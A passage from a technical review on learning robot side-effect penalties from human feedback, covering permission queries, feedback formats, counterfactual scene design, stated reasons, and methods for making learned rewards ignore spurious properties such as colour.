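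Zhang and colleagues then suppose that the robot may interrupt the person only once, to ask about k things. It chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most it could lose by not having asked a different question of the same size. Suppose a household robot has these options:

| Route | Time | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|
| Through the study | 18 seconds | Open the door and move a chair |
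| Across the rug | 20 seconds | Dirty the rug |
| Past the box | 22 seconds | Move the box |
| The long way round | 30 seconds | None |

If the agent can ask about only one thing, it should ask about the rug. At worst, the rug is locked and the box would have been free, and the agent loses 8 seconds, whereas asking about the box could lose it 10. If it can ask about two things, the best pair is the door and the chair, which leaves out the rug. That pair risks a loss of 10 seconds, and every other pair risks 12.

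Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 random layouts of a 6×6 grid with ten carpets. It always found a question as good as the one from an exhaustive search, and found it faster. A simpler greedy method nearly matched it for small questions, but fell behind when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four.

That method needs a safe route to fall back on. The sequel, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), covers a robot that has none. The robot asks one question at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. Suppose there are two possible routes. Both cross a rug, and one also requires moving a chair and the other opening a door. The probability that the robot may cross the rug is 0.5, and the probability is 0.6 each for moving the chair and opening the door. Asking about the rug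 first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out both routes. Starting with the chair or the door, which are more likely to be allowed, takes 2.24.

The 2020 algorithm scores each question by its expected progress towards either proving that no safe plan exists or finding one. To prove that none exists, the robot must find at least one locked thing on every route. To find a safe plan, it needs permission for at least one thing in every set that would block all the routes if locked. In grids with 10 to 14 carpets, the algorithm asked close to the smallest possible number of questions. With 14 carpets, computing the exact optimum took about 41 seconds per question, while the algorithm was much faster.

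In both papers, the robot learns nothing about one object from an answer about another. This keeps it safe, but a robot allowed to dirty nine carpets still treats the tenth as locked, and it would have to ask about every new glass. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one question can cover all boxes if they are known to have the same status. A learned penalty could group unfamiliar objects in this way. The robot could sensibly plan first, find the unfamiliar objects that affect its route, and then ask about whichever property decides the penalty for most of them.

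### Querying where the penalty was wrong

Anand and Saisubramanian choose both the situations and the feedback format for learning a side-effect penalty. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. Group the states into clusters with similar features.
2. Pick at least one state from every cluster, and more from clusters where the latest feedback differed most from the model's earlier predictions. The method measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
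3. Choose a feedback format f and ask about all the selected states.
4. Retrain the model that predicts the severity of side effects, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The format with the highest score wins, where the score is

ψ(f) / (V_f × C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε))

Here ψ(f) is the chance that the person will respond in format f, C(f) is the effort that takes, and V_f is the mismatch between feedback and model that remained after training on that format. The last term favours formats that the robot has rarely used. In it, t is the round number, n_f is the number of responses in format f so far, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

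One of the formats, ranking, is a contrastive query. The person sees two actions for the same state and picks the safer one, and the method labels the other as unacceptable. If both are safe, the person picks at random and the method labels a safe action as unacceptable. This may partly explain why ranking did worse alone than combined with corrections. The best order of formats also varied, with demonstrations working better before corrections in a box-pushing task and after them in the vase domain.

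Across four simulated domains, the adaptive method reduced side effects about as well as the alternatives or better. In the navigation domain, where some damage was unavoidable, its average task cost was 49.2, compared with 36.1 for an agent that ignored side effects and 51.4 for one given the true penalty. All feedback was simulated or came from existing recordings, and the method assumes answers are immediate and accurate.

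The method can only look for errors among the features it receives. In the vase domain, these features distinguish only three types of state, so no question would be chosen to test colour. If the designer clusters on every property in the hall-table grid, sampling each cluster becomes much more useful, because some questions then cover combinations that the person has never labelled.

### Editing a scene until the robot behaves differently

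A person who watches a robot make a mistake may not know which property caused it. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023), Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues find a candidate by editing the scene. Suppose the robot makes a detour around a blue cushion. The person demonstrates the direct route, and the system tries changes to the scene, looking for

the fewest edits such that |robot's action − person's action| < ε at every step

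If changing a cushion's colour to red would make the robot drive straight past it, the robot is relying on colour, so the system shows the person the red version and asks whether colour should matter. If the person says colour is irrelevant, the system can also retrain on copies of the demonstration with the cushion in other colours.

The same search would work for a glass the robot fails to avoid. The person demonstrates a detour, and the smallest edit that makes the robot take it may be colouring the glass blue.

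In a pilot study, five people tried to list the relevant properties without such help, and none did better than chance. Two included too many properties because they weren't sure how the robot used them. Three included too few because they didn't imagine how the scene could vary. When the task was to put an object on the blue pan, they selected the target's colour and forgot that a future target might not be a pan.

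The main study collected 240 responses from 20 people in three simulated domains. In all three, people who saw the edited scenes identified the property behind a failure significantly more often. The benefit was largest in a tabletop domain with 29 shapes and 81 colours, which is encouraging for use in households, where there are many properties to consider.

When the task made a property relevant, people correctly rejected the edited version 79% of the time. The remaining errors would be serious for a penalty, because someone who wrongly calls fragility irrelevant is telling the robot to ignore what it should protect. Requiring a second answer would therefore matter more for safety when removing a property from a penalty than when adding one.

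Peng and colleagues assigned the goals and used ideal demonstrations to generate the edits, so the study didn't test how well people report their own preferences. The system also needs a list of the properties that can vary and an editor that can change them, and it searches the possible edits by brute force.

### Choosing among recordings

Sometimes a designer can't create new scenes and has only a fixed set of recordings. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* tests this situation for learned rewards. In three of its six tasks, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water, and the water ripples while the agent moves. Good runs end with the agent standing still at the goal, so calm water predicts success, even though the water would become calm wherever the agent stopped.

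IMPEC, the method in the 2024 study, keeps a list of runs sorted from best to worst. It picks the new run whose place in the list would reveal most about the reward, and finds that place by asking for a few comparisons. If the new run is better than the tenth run, it must also be better than every run below the tenth, so the method can infer many comparisons without asking for them.

In a task with lava to avoid, IMPEC earned an average return of 17.7 with 300 comparisons, against 8.7 for comparing random pairs. Random pairs needed about ten times as much data to become as reliable. IMPEC had the highest average in five of the six tasks, but with five runs per method, most of its differences from random pairs weren't statistically significant at the 5% level. In a separate test, IMPEC failed in 2 of 25 runs, while random pairs failed in 6, as did choosing pairs by information gain without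 keeping the list.

So choosing comparisons well can help, but it can't make up for recordings that contain no exceptions to the correlation. In the tasks with misleading positions or colours, the training levels included exceptions 10% of the time.

### Designing the scene together with the question

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, creates scenes that distinguish between candidate rewards. It represents a reward as a weighted sum of features and keeps a probability distribution over the weights. To generate a question in a given scene, it samples many sets of weights and keeps a few that differ strongly. It then computes the best route under each set and selects the pair of routes with the highest information gain. An outer search varies the scene to find one where the best pair is more informative.

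In the original hall, a penalty on fragility and a penalty on blueness produce the same route, so comparing their routes would teach the robot nothing. A designed scene could put a clear glass on the left of a narrow corridor and a blue cushion on the right. The robot would bump the cushion under the fragility penalty and break the glass under the blueness penalty. The robot could then learn from the person's choice of route which penalty better fits their preferences.

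With ten simulated users per domain, the correlation between learned and true rewards reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee across a table and 0.906 for delivering food through streets. Removing either the imagined preferences or the scene design gave worse or slower results.

Tung and colleagues also had 25 people answer six questions per task. In the coffee task, where the robot was supposed to avoid electronics, the median correlation was 0.97 with CRED, 0.75 with random routes in random scenes, and 0.51 with routes based on the average of the current distribution. The difference between 0.97 and 0.75 wasn't statistically significant. For deliveries, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. People also found CRED's questions less demanding. A few people's answers led to poor rewards, possibly because they hadn't followed the instructions.

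The coffee task in the user study had separate features for fruit, accessories and electronics, so the designers had already sorted the objects into kinds. The experiment shows that scene design can quickly find the right weights for known groups, but not that it can find the groups themselves. Computing time is another limit. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), an earlier version of the work, notes that training a policy for every sampled set of weights can take a long time.

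### Telling the person what the question is about

The person may not notice the difference a question is meant to test. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot names the feature it is unsure about. It looks for features that vary a lot across demonstrations, since people keep the things they attend to fairly constant. If someone carries a cup upright every time but passes the laptop at very different distances, the robot says it is uncertain about the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

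Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) replaces those demonstrations with comparisons. The method keeps what the demonstrations revealed about well-taught features, discards what they suggested about poorly taught ones, and sets the weights of apparently irrelevant features close to zero. The questions then focus on the poorly taught features. Across 20 simulated set-ups, this improved the learned reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions compared with standard active learning, and by 30.8% in the best case. In a study with 12 people, targeting the questions and naming the feature each helped, and combining them helped more.

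This way of detecting gaps would probably fail on the hall table, where the candidate properties don't vary between the penalised things, so the method could classify them all as well taught. A designer should therefore check for properties that always occur together as well as properties that vary. In simulations where only one feature was poorly taught, repeatedly naming it improved results at first but then worsened them, because the answers no longer showed how that feature trades off against the others.

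### Edits that change two properties at once

It's often hard to change one property alone. A plastic copy of the vase isn't fragile, but it is also cheaper and lighter. Moving the vase to the kitchen changes the room and perhaps the floor it would fall on. An image editor that recolours a glass may also make it look like plastic.

Suppose the robot asks about the plastic copy to test whether fragility matters. If the person still objects, neither fragility nor a high price is necessary for the objection. If the person no longer objects, either could be the reason, and the robot needs another case, such as a cheap glass vase. The remedy is to enter the edited object in the grid as a new row and fill in all its properties again, instead of copying the old row and changing one entry.

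Unlisted properties are a particular danger for methods that search for informative scenes, because these methods calculate information gain from the listed features alone. In the corridor example, the cushion is also soft and the glass is also small. If those properties aren't in the grid, the method will attribute the person's whole choice to fragility or blueness. Repeating the question with different objects, such as a clear lamp and a blue plastic bucket, makes it less likely that an unlisted property coincides with fragility or blueness every time.

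### Cases that cannot be staged or pictured

*Asking Smarter Questions* used a simulator for its questions because running arbitrary robot motions around people is dangerous. A safety filter would prevent the harm, but people would then see only acceptable behaviour, and a reward learned from such data tends to give high values to behaviour they would have rejected. The bad cases matter most for a penalty, so a simulated breakage is much better than a filtered demonstration.

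A person can sometimes set up a harmless comparison instead. Ngui and colleagues let the person give corrections by moving things in the scene as well as by correcting the robot's movement. Someone could take the vase off the hall table and let the robot pass the empty spot to test whether the place matters.

When a picture can't show the property, as with ownership, the question has to state it in words: "Suppose this cup were Ben's." The robot should state the unchanged facts as well, because a person who hears that the vase is now Ben's may also assume that Ben bought it cheaply. (The robot could also ask why the person objects.)

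### People who answer inconsistently

The question counts so far assume that every answer is correct. If the person answers wrongly 10% of the time, the best yes-or-no question yields 0.53 bits of information instead of 1, and the person answers all four minimal pairs correctly only 66% of the time. Asking about each pair three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 89%, but takes 12 questions instead of four.

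Repeating a question helps only if the errors are independent. Someone who mistakes acrylic for glass will make the same mistake three times. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a way to measure errors that vary between repetitions. It asked the same people the same questions about who should receive a kidney in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. A designer could repeat a few household questions days apart to estimate how often the answers change.

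CRED and *Asking Smarter Questions* build errors into the model. In CRED, the probability that the person prefers route A to route B is

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

so mistakes are more likely when the routes are nearly as good as each other. If A is better by 1, the person picks it 73% of the time, and if A is better by 3, 95% of the time. Suppose fragility and blueness are equally likely at first, and each predicts a difference of 1 in opposite directions. Three consistent answers then raise the probability of one candidate to 95%. Larger contrasts need fewer answers, which favours asking about a fine wine glass over asking about a thick jar.

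IMPEC is more vulnerable to wrong answers because it derives many comparisons from a few answers. One wrong answer can put a run in the wrong half of the list, and the method then derives false comparisons with every run between its correct position and its assigned one. The 2024 study kept the noise in the answers low and lists sensitivity to noisy preferences as a limitation.

Contradictory answers can come from a property missing from the grid as well as from a mistake. A person might object to knocking over the vase on Monday but not on Tuesday because it held water and flowers only on Monday, and the grid has no column for what the vase holds. Before averaging the two answers, the robot should ask again about Monday's exact case. If the person still objects, the grid is probably missing a property.

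## Asking the person for the reason

The questions so far ask whether the person objects, and the robot has to infer the reason from several answers. It can also ask the person why they object. Another objection about a blue, fragile thing of Ana's on the hall table would give the robot no new information. But if exactly one of those four properties matters and each is equally likely, the answer "because it would break" provides 2 bits, as much as two well-chosen yes-or-no questions.

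If the person's rule might combine several properties, the robot has to decide whether the answer is complete. If "because it would break" is only part of the reason, seven of the 15 possible rules remain, such as "fragile and blue". If it is the whole reason, only "fragile" remains. So what the robot learns depends partly on what it assumes about the properties the person didn't mention.

### Which feature mattered most

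Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added a *feature query* to each comparison. A person watches two routes for a simulated car, picks the better one, and then says which feature was most responsible for the preference. The method assumes that the person names feature f with probability

P(f) = e^(β·w_f·d_f) / Σᵢ e^(β·wᵢ·dᵢ)

Here w_f is the feature's weight in the person's reward, d_f is how much the two routes differ in that feature, and β measures how reliably the person answers.

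Suppose the robot asks whether knocking over the vase or the rubber ball is worse. The two objects differ by 1 on all four properties, β is 1, and only one property has nonzero weight, 3. The verdict "the vase" leaves each property with a 25% probability of being the one with weight, but the answer "because it's fragile" raises the probability for fragility to 87%. If both objects were Ana's, the difference d would be zero for ownership, and the person would be unlikely to name ownership even if it mattered.

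Basu and colleagues tested the method on seven driving features, such as speed and distance to other cars. Simulated users with 20 different sets of true weights answered up to 40 queries each. The learner found the weights faster when the users also answered feature queries, even when they made mistakes at rates estimated from a pilot study. The people in that pilot compared routes more consistently when they answered feature queries too. The fitted reliability of their comparisons was 5.65 with feature queries and 1.6 without, so for a difference in reward of 0.5, the predicted rate of correct answers is 94% instead of 69%. Their comparisons may have been more consistent partly because the method chose pairs of routes that differed in only a few features.

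Letting simulated users answer "I don't know" also helped. In one example, it raised the probability of the true weights after 40 queries from 0.012 to 0.016. But the probability fell to 0.003 when the method tried to predict these answers and choose its questions accordingly.

In the main user study, ten students answered 20 queries of each type. They then compared the two resulting driving styles in ten new situations and chose the one learned with feature queries 74% of the time. But the method needs features that people can understand, and a person can't name a feature that isn't on the list.

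### What people leave unsaid

In a feature query, the person names only the most important feature, so the others may still matter. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) instead asked people to describe all the features that were important to a choice, and treated any feature people left out as irrelevant. They then created new comparisons by swapping the values of the irrelevant features between the two options and keeping the person's original choice.

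If the person says that knocking over the vase is worse than knocking the ball "because it's fragile", the method can swap colour, owner and place between the two objects in every combination. This turns one comparison into eight, including one in which knocking over an unowned red vase on the floor is still worse than knocking Ana's blue ball on the hall table. A weighted sum that gives the vase a penalty 10 points higher in all eight must put a weight of 10 on fragility and 0 on everything else.

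The person's silence about a feature can be interpreted in two ways. The first treats the feature as irrelevant in general and gives it any possible value. The second swaps only the values that occur in the pair, and Peng and colleagues chose it because it is more cautious. The difference matters when someone compares Ana's vase with Ana's cushion. They have no reason to mention ownership, and the second interpretation correctly leaves open whether ownership matters.

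One test of the method involved choosing mushrooms described by six features, each with three possible values. As well as asking which mushroom was better overall, the method asked about individual features, such as which mushroom had the better colour. With simulated users, the full method learned an accurate reward from fewer examples than a version that used only overall comparisons, particularly when only one feature mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task with 20 reward functions, for which real people wrote descriptions and GPT-4 converted these into lists of relevant features.

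In a study with 36 people, 12 per type of query, the full method again did better than comparisons alone. Giving descriptions didn't make the task significantly slower or more frustrating, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected with groups of 12. The researchers gave participants the reward functions to apply, so the study shows that people can describe a rule they have been given, but it doesn't show that they know their own reasons.

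A person may also say nothing about a feature because they forgot it. Merker and colleagues note that when a feature varies across demonstrations, it may be unimportant, or the person may not have been paying attention to it. They told 12 people about all four objectives of a robot task, then collected further demonstrations in three ways. Demonstrations given after the robot named the feature it was unsure about improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. The reward got worse by 0.018 without guidance, and by 0.016 when people first watched the robot's current behaviour. The learner also assumed that the guided demonstrations focused on the named feature, so the guidance was not the only difference between the methods. A household robot could ask "Does it matter that the vase is Ana's?" before treating ownership as irrelevant.

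### Using reasons with camera images

Peng and colleagues could swap features because they had a list of them. Camera images come with no such list, so the person's reason has to influence what a network learns from pixels. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained agents to pick the odd one out among four objects. During training, the correct object was always unique in colour, shape and texture. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture.

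Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour. Other agents also learned to predict a sentence that explained the choice by one of three features, and they followed that feature in over 85% of tests, whichever it was. The rewards were the same in every condition, so the explanations caused the difference. In related tasks, explanations helped when the agent had to predict them but not when it received them as input, and irrelevant explanations didn't help. A program generated the explanations, and the agents needed many repetitions because they started with no knowledge of language.

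Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, instead attach a reason to each comparison. In their method, ReCouPLe, a trainable network turns a stretch of robot behaviour τ into a vector φ(τ). A language model whose weights stay fixed turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. The reward is φ(τ)·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ(τ) into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

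φ∥(τ) = (φ(τ)·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ⊥(τ) = φ(τ) − φ∥(τ)

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ. Let Δ∥ and Δ⊥ be the amounts by which the preferred behaviour exceeds the other one in each part, and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Training minimises a weighted sum of these terms, with either the equality or the inequality term:

| Term | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | −log σ(Δ∥) | The part along the reason has to predict the preference |
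| Equality | Δ⊥² | The other part has to be the same for both behaviours |
| Inequality | −log σ(Δ∥ − Δ⊥) − log σ(Δ∥ + Δ⊥) | The other part may differ, but by less |
| Ratio | max(0, \|r∥\| / (\|r∥\| + \|r⊥\| + ε) − α) | The part along the reason can't take over the whole reward |

In the last row, α is the largest share allowed and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

For example, suppose vectors have two coordinates, the reason points along the first, and θ is (1, 1). A route around the vase has the vector (3, 2) and a route that hits it has (1, 0). The rewards are 5 and 1, so the ordinary loss, −log σ(4), is already about 0.02, and standard training would change little. But half of the reward difference comes from the second coordinate, which could encode colour. The equality term is 2² = 4, and training reduces it by bringing the second coordinates together.

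The formulas also show a possible difficulty for penalties. The reason's part of the reward, (φ·ψ)(ψ·θ)/‖ψ‖², is zero if ψ and θ are at right angles. The cube tasks below avoid this problem because "larger cube" appears in both the task description and the reason. "Carry the laundry to the bedroom" and "the vase would break" may have much less in common.

### The cube experiments

Hwang and colleagues used four simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling and always blue for pushing and placing. The reason was always that the cube is larger. The test swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward ranked the correct behaviour higher. With camera images and 500 comparisons per task, the results for picking were:

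| Method | Original colours, two tasks | Swapped, two tasks | Swapped, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several tasks, no reasons | 0.870 | 0.167 | 0.533 |
| Reasons as an extra score, no projection | 0.847 | 0.290 | 0.807 |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 0.940 | 0.433 | 0.960 |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 0.980 | 0.707 | 0.960 |

The score of a standard model trained on picking alone fell from 0.833 to 0.167 when the colours changed places. On pulling, it fell from 1.000 to 0.053, so the model was choosing almost entirely by colour.

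The number of tasks accounts for some of ReCouPLe's improvement. With four tasks, a model without reasons reached 0.533 on picking, because the red cube was correct in two tasks and wrong in the other two. With two tasks, the model without reasons stayed at 0.167, so the gain to 0.707 came from using the reasons.

But ReCouPLe probably needed the opposite colours as well. If it had trained on picking alone, the network could have encoded redness along the direction for "the cube is larger" and still kept the reason and equality terms low, because nothing in the data would have distinguished red from large. With pushing added, encoding redness along that direction would give the wrong answer for half the data, unless the network treated the two tasks differently. Hwang and colleagues trained ReCouPLe on two or four tasks but never on one, so their experiments don't show what a reason achieves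 when the correlation has no exceptions, as with the hall table.

Another set of experiments replaced the images with a list of each cube's colour, size and position, and used 1,000 comparisons per task. These also tested what happens when only some comparisons come with reasons:

| Training on two tasks | Picking, swapped | Placing, swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0.600 | 0.820 |
| Equality version, reasons for 25% | 0.783 | 0.940 |
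| Equality version, reasons for 50% | 0.767 | 0.947 |
| Equality version, reasons for all | 0.820 | 0.940 |

A person could therefore explain one objection in four and keep most of the benefit. Replacing the single reason with 16 paraphrases, such as "object is larger" and "smaller cube is not picked", raised the equality version's accuracy on picking from 0.820 to 0.867.

The advantage nearly disappeared with these inputs and four tasks. The equality version averaged 0.878 across the tasks, compared with 0.864 for the model without reasons. Removing the equality term lowered ReCouPLe's average to 0.745, so using a reason without restricting the rest of the vector did worse than using no reason.

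People at home will have more than one reason. One test used four or five different reasons per task and misleading background colours, which the training tasks again paired with opposite outcomes. After the backgrounds were swapped, the inequality version did best, scoring 0.793 and 0.900 on the two tasks, while the model without reasons scored 0.367 and 0.227.

All of these tests were simulated, and a program supplied the reasons. For the cubes, every reason was correct. For the tasks with several reasons, the program computed how much each part of the true reward contributed to the preference and usually named a part that contributed a lot. Real people may be less accurate, and Hwang and colleagues list noisy reasons as a limitation.

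### How well people know their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their best-known experiment, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked why. *Stranger than Fiction* uses this experiment as an example of *confabulation*, which means answering a question without knowing the answer and without intending to deceive.

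In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people compared pairs of AI replies, which is the kind of labelling that reward models learn from. After four of each person's 20 choices, the next page presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. They did not object in 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected reply. Their preferences were probably weak, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. In earlier work on moral attitudes, people noticed between 33% and 50% of such swaps. A robot should still ask for the reason while the case is in view, because the person might otherwise justify an objection that the robot had recorded wrongly.

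More recent evidence is more favourable to self-reports. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and those fitted to the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Observers who saw all of someone's choices, and earned more for accuracy, still estimated the weights less accurately than the people who had made the choices. However, individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no trait the researchers measured reliably predicted it.

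The two sets of results are compatible. Morris and colleagues listed the attributes and told people beforehand to notice how they chose, whereas the shoppers had to identify an influence they were unlikely to suspect. A robot should therefore get better reasons by showing the person a list of properties, as long as the person can also answer "something else". If a person's verdict depended on something they would consider irrelevant, such as where an object stood, their stated reason may be a better guide to what they want than the verdict.

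The robot can also check a reason against a verdict on an altered case. Suppose people name the right property 80% of the time, their errors are spread evenly over the other three, and 10% of their verdicts are wrong. If the person says "fragile" and then objects to knocking over a clear wine glass that is in the kitchen and isn't Ana's, the probability that fragility is the right property rises from 80% to 97%.

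### When the robot misunderstands the word

An accurate reason helps only if the robot connects the words to the right property. If it has to learn what "fragile" means from the vase, the cup, the bowl and the ball, then blueness fits the word as well as breakability does, and the ambiguity that was in the penalty is now in the meaning of the word.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls this kind of failure a *reasoning shortcut*, in which a model predicts the right labels from concepts that have unintended meanings. Such a shortcut is hard to notice in a learned penalty, because a person who inspects the rule reads "penalise damage to fragile things" and has no reason to correct it. Lampinen and colleagues' agents, however, could learn what each word referred to because the particular colours, shapes and textures occurred in different combinations across episodes, even though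 the correct object was always unique in all three respects.

Misunderstanding a reason can be worse than not having one. Suppose the person calls the vase "delicate", and the robot takes this to refer to the vase's colour. Peng and colleagues' method would then treat fragility as unmentioned and swap it between the vase and the ball. From the eight resulting comparisons, the linear model learns a weight of 10 on blueness and 0 on fragility. It therefore gives the green wine glass no penalty, whereas it gave a penalty of 2.5 without any reason.

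A pretrained model can supply a meaning for "fragile" that doesn't come from the hall table, although it may still mistake acrylic for glass. The robot can check its understanding by pointing out what it would call fragile in another room. If it includes the blue cushion or leaves out the wine glass, the person can correct its understanding of the word before the robot uses it in the penalty. If the person gives a reason that matches nothing on the robot's list, such as "it was my grandmother's", the robot should add a new property instead of choosing the nearest one.

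## Training the penalty to ignore irrelevant properties

Even if the person tells the robot that colour doesn't matter, the designer still has to build this fact into the fitted penalty. Four common ways to do this are to delete the colour feature, add recoloured copies of the examples with the same labels, penalise any change in the output when the colour changes, or train in several homes where colour correlates with different things.

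### Deleting the feature

In the linear model from the hall table, each of the four properties has a weight of 2.5. Deleting a column spreads the 10 points over the columns that remain:

| Object | What the person means | All four properties | Without colour | Without colour and place | Fragility only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green wine glass, kitchen | 10 | 2.5 | 3.33 | 5 | 10 |
| Blue glass lamp, kitchen | 10 | 5 | 3.33 | 5 | 10 |
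| Blue cushion, sofa | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana's red cushion, sofa | 0 | 2.5 | 3.33 | 5 | 0 |

Deleting the colour feature fixes the predicted penalty for the blue cushion but makes two other predictions worse. The penalty for Ana's cushion rises because some of the weight on colour moves to ownership. The penalty for the lamp falls because its blue colour had been making up for part of the missing weight on fragility.

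Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, analyse this effect for linear models with fewer examples than features. Whether deletion helps depends partly on how the deleted feature relates to the target in cases unlike the training examples, so even a data set in which the two are independent doesn't guarantee an improvement. They also show that removing one spurious feature can make a model more sensitive to the others. For example, a network that detected lipstick in photographs of celebrities became less robust to earrings when they removed hair colour. It therefore seems best to delete all the properties known to be irrelevant together. (Deletion didn't help Tien and colleagues' feeding robot, which misused a relevant input.)

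The designer can remove colour from camera images by converting them to greyscale, but this may also remove clues to what an object is made of.

### Altered copies and invariance losses

The designer can make the penalty ignore colour without deleting the blueness column by adding a red copy of the vase with the same penalty of 10. The other three weights must then add up to 10 by themselves, so the weight on blueness has to be 0. In the linear model, this gives the same penalty as deleting the column. Software can recolour a camera image, but each further irrelevant yes-or-no property doubles the number of copies needed.

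An *invariance loss* adds a term to the training objective:

λ × (f(x) − f(x′))²

Here f is the predicted penalty, x is an object, x′ is the same object in another colour, and λ sets the strength of the term. In the linear model, the term is λ times the square of the weight on blueness, and training again gives blueness a weight of 0 and each of the other properties a weight of 3.33. The term needs no labels, so the designer can also apply it to objects nobody has judged. ReCouPLe's equality term applies a similar idea to whatever a stated reason leaves out.

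### Training in several homes

A designer who doesn't know which properties are irrelevant may be able to find them by comparing homes. Suppose every blue thing in one home is fragile, but half the blue things in another home are cushions. The rule "blue things have a penalty of 10" fits the first home exactly. In the second home, blue things have an average penalty of 5, so the rule fits best when multiplied by a half. The rule "fragile things have a penalty of 10" fits best when multiplied by 1 in both homes.

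*Invariant risk minimisation* turns this comparison into a training objective:

Σₑ [Lₑ(f) + λ (dLₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)²]

Lₑ is the prediction error in home e, and w is a number that multiplies the model's output. The derivative is zero if no small rescaling would improve the fit in that home, so the second term favours rules that need no rescaling in any home. If fragility and blueness always occur together, this objective can't separate them.

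*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) applied this objective to learned rewards. In a grid world, three groups of demonstrators took different routes to the same goal, and one group supplied most of the demonstrations. Ordinary training overfitted to that group's demonstrations, while the invariant version learned a reward that took all the routes into account. Ovinnikov and colleagues also learned rewards for five simulated walking robots, then changed the robots' physics and trained new policies on these rewards. When they varied body mass, the invariant rewards gave better results for three robots and did no harm for the other two. However, they selected the best values of λ separately for each robot, which favours their method.

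The method requires the designer to record where each demonstration came from, and it treats differences between demonstrators as noise around a shared goal. If only Ben minds damage to library books, a penalty trained to be invariant across residents may not penalize that damage.

When the data already contain exceptions, rebalancing them is a simpler option. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. In the training demonstrations, horizontal pulls had occurred more often against a white background. In tests with that background, the robot succeeded 44% of the time. It often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and that book fell. A method called Cupid identified the demonstrations responsible for these failures, and rebalancing the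 data raised success to 84%.

A person can also create the missing variation by moving objects. When Ngui and colleagues kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop away from it, one of their models learned a cost attached to the laptop itself. Their two graph networks still assigned high cost to too wide an area.

### Properties that matter only in some contexts

All four methods can fail if the "irrelevant" property sometimes matters. Suppose the person says that an object's position doesn't matter, meaning that a glass is as fragile in the kitchen as in the hall. But a bump knocks a glass off a table only if it stands near the edge. Given one label of 10 for bumping a glass at the edge and one of 0 for bumping it mid-table, a model that minimises squared error makes these predictions:

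| Treatment of position | Glass at the edge | Glass mid-table |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 10 | 0 |
| Delete it | 5 | 5 |
| Add moved copies with unchanged labels | 5 | 5 |
| Invariance loss with λ = 1 | 6.67 | 3.33 |

Training in several homes can fail too. If the tables in one home have raised rims, the distance to the edge predicts damage only in the other homes, so the invariance term penalizes its use. A designer who foresees the problem can delete the room coordinates and keep the distance to the edge.

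Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Reliability*, give an example from driving. A car shouldn't normally copy the speed of the car in the next lane, but at a crosswalk, that car's braking may reveal a hidden pedestrian. In their method, people label the relevant features in a small part of the training data. One model learns to predict the relevant features for each input, and another learns to ignore the rest. This improved results by about 15% in control tasks, 6% in image classification and 5% on real driving data. The method isn't designed for contexts absent from training, which an unfamiliar home may well contain.

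*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) instead presents a method that learns how context changes each feature's importance. For example, a robot's distance from a stove matters only when the stove is hot. A person sees two situations and says which one respects a given feature better, or that they are equal. The method uses these answers to learn an adjusted version of the feature, then learns the reward from ordinary comparisons. With simulated users, it reached the same accuracy as the alternatives with a tenth as many ordinary comparisons. But it didn't fully learn that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off, because randomly chosen questions covered such cases poorly. A household penalty with this fault would still make the robot take small detours around harmless things.

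In a study with 12 people, the adjusted features matched the participants' preferences significantly better than the original ones. Only six of them broadly agreed on how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, so a designer can't safely copy such rules from one household to another.

### Masked IRL

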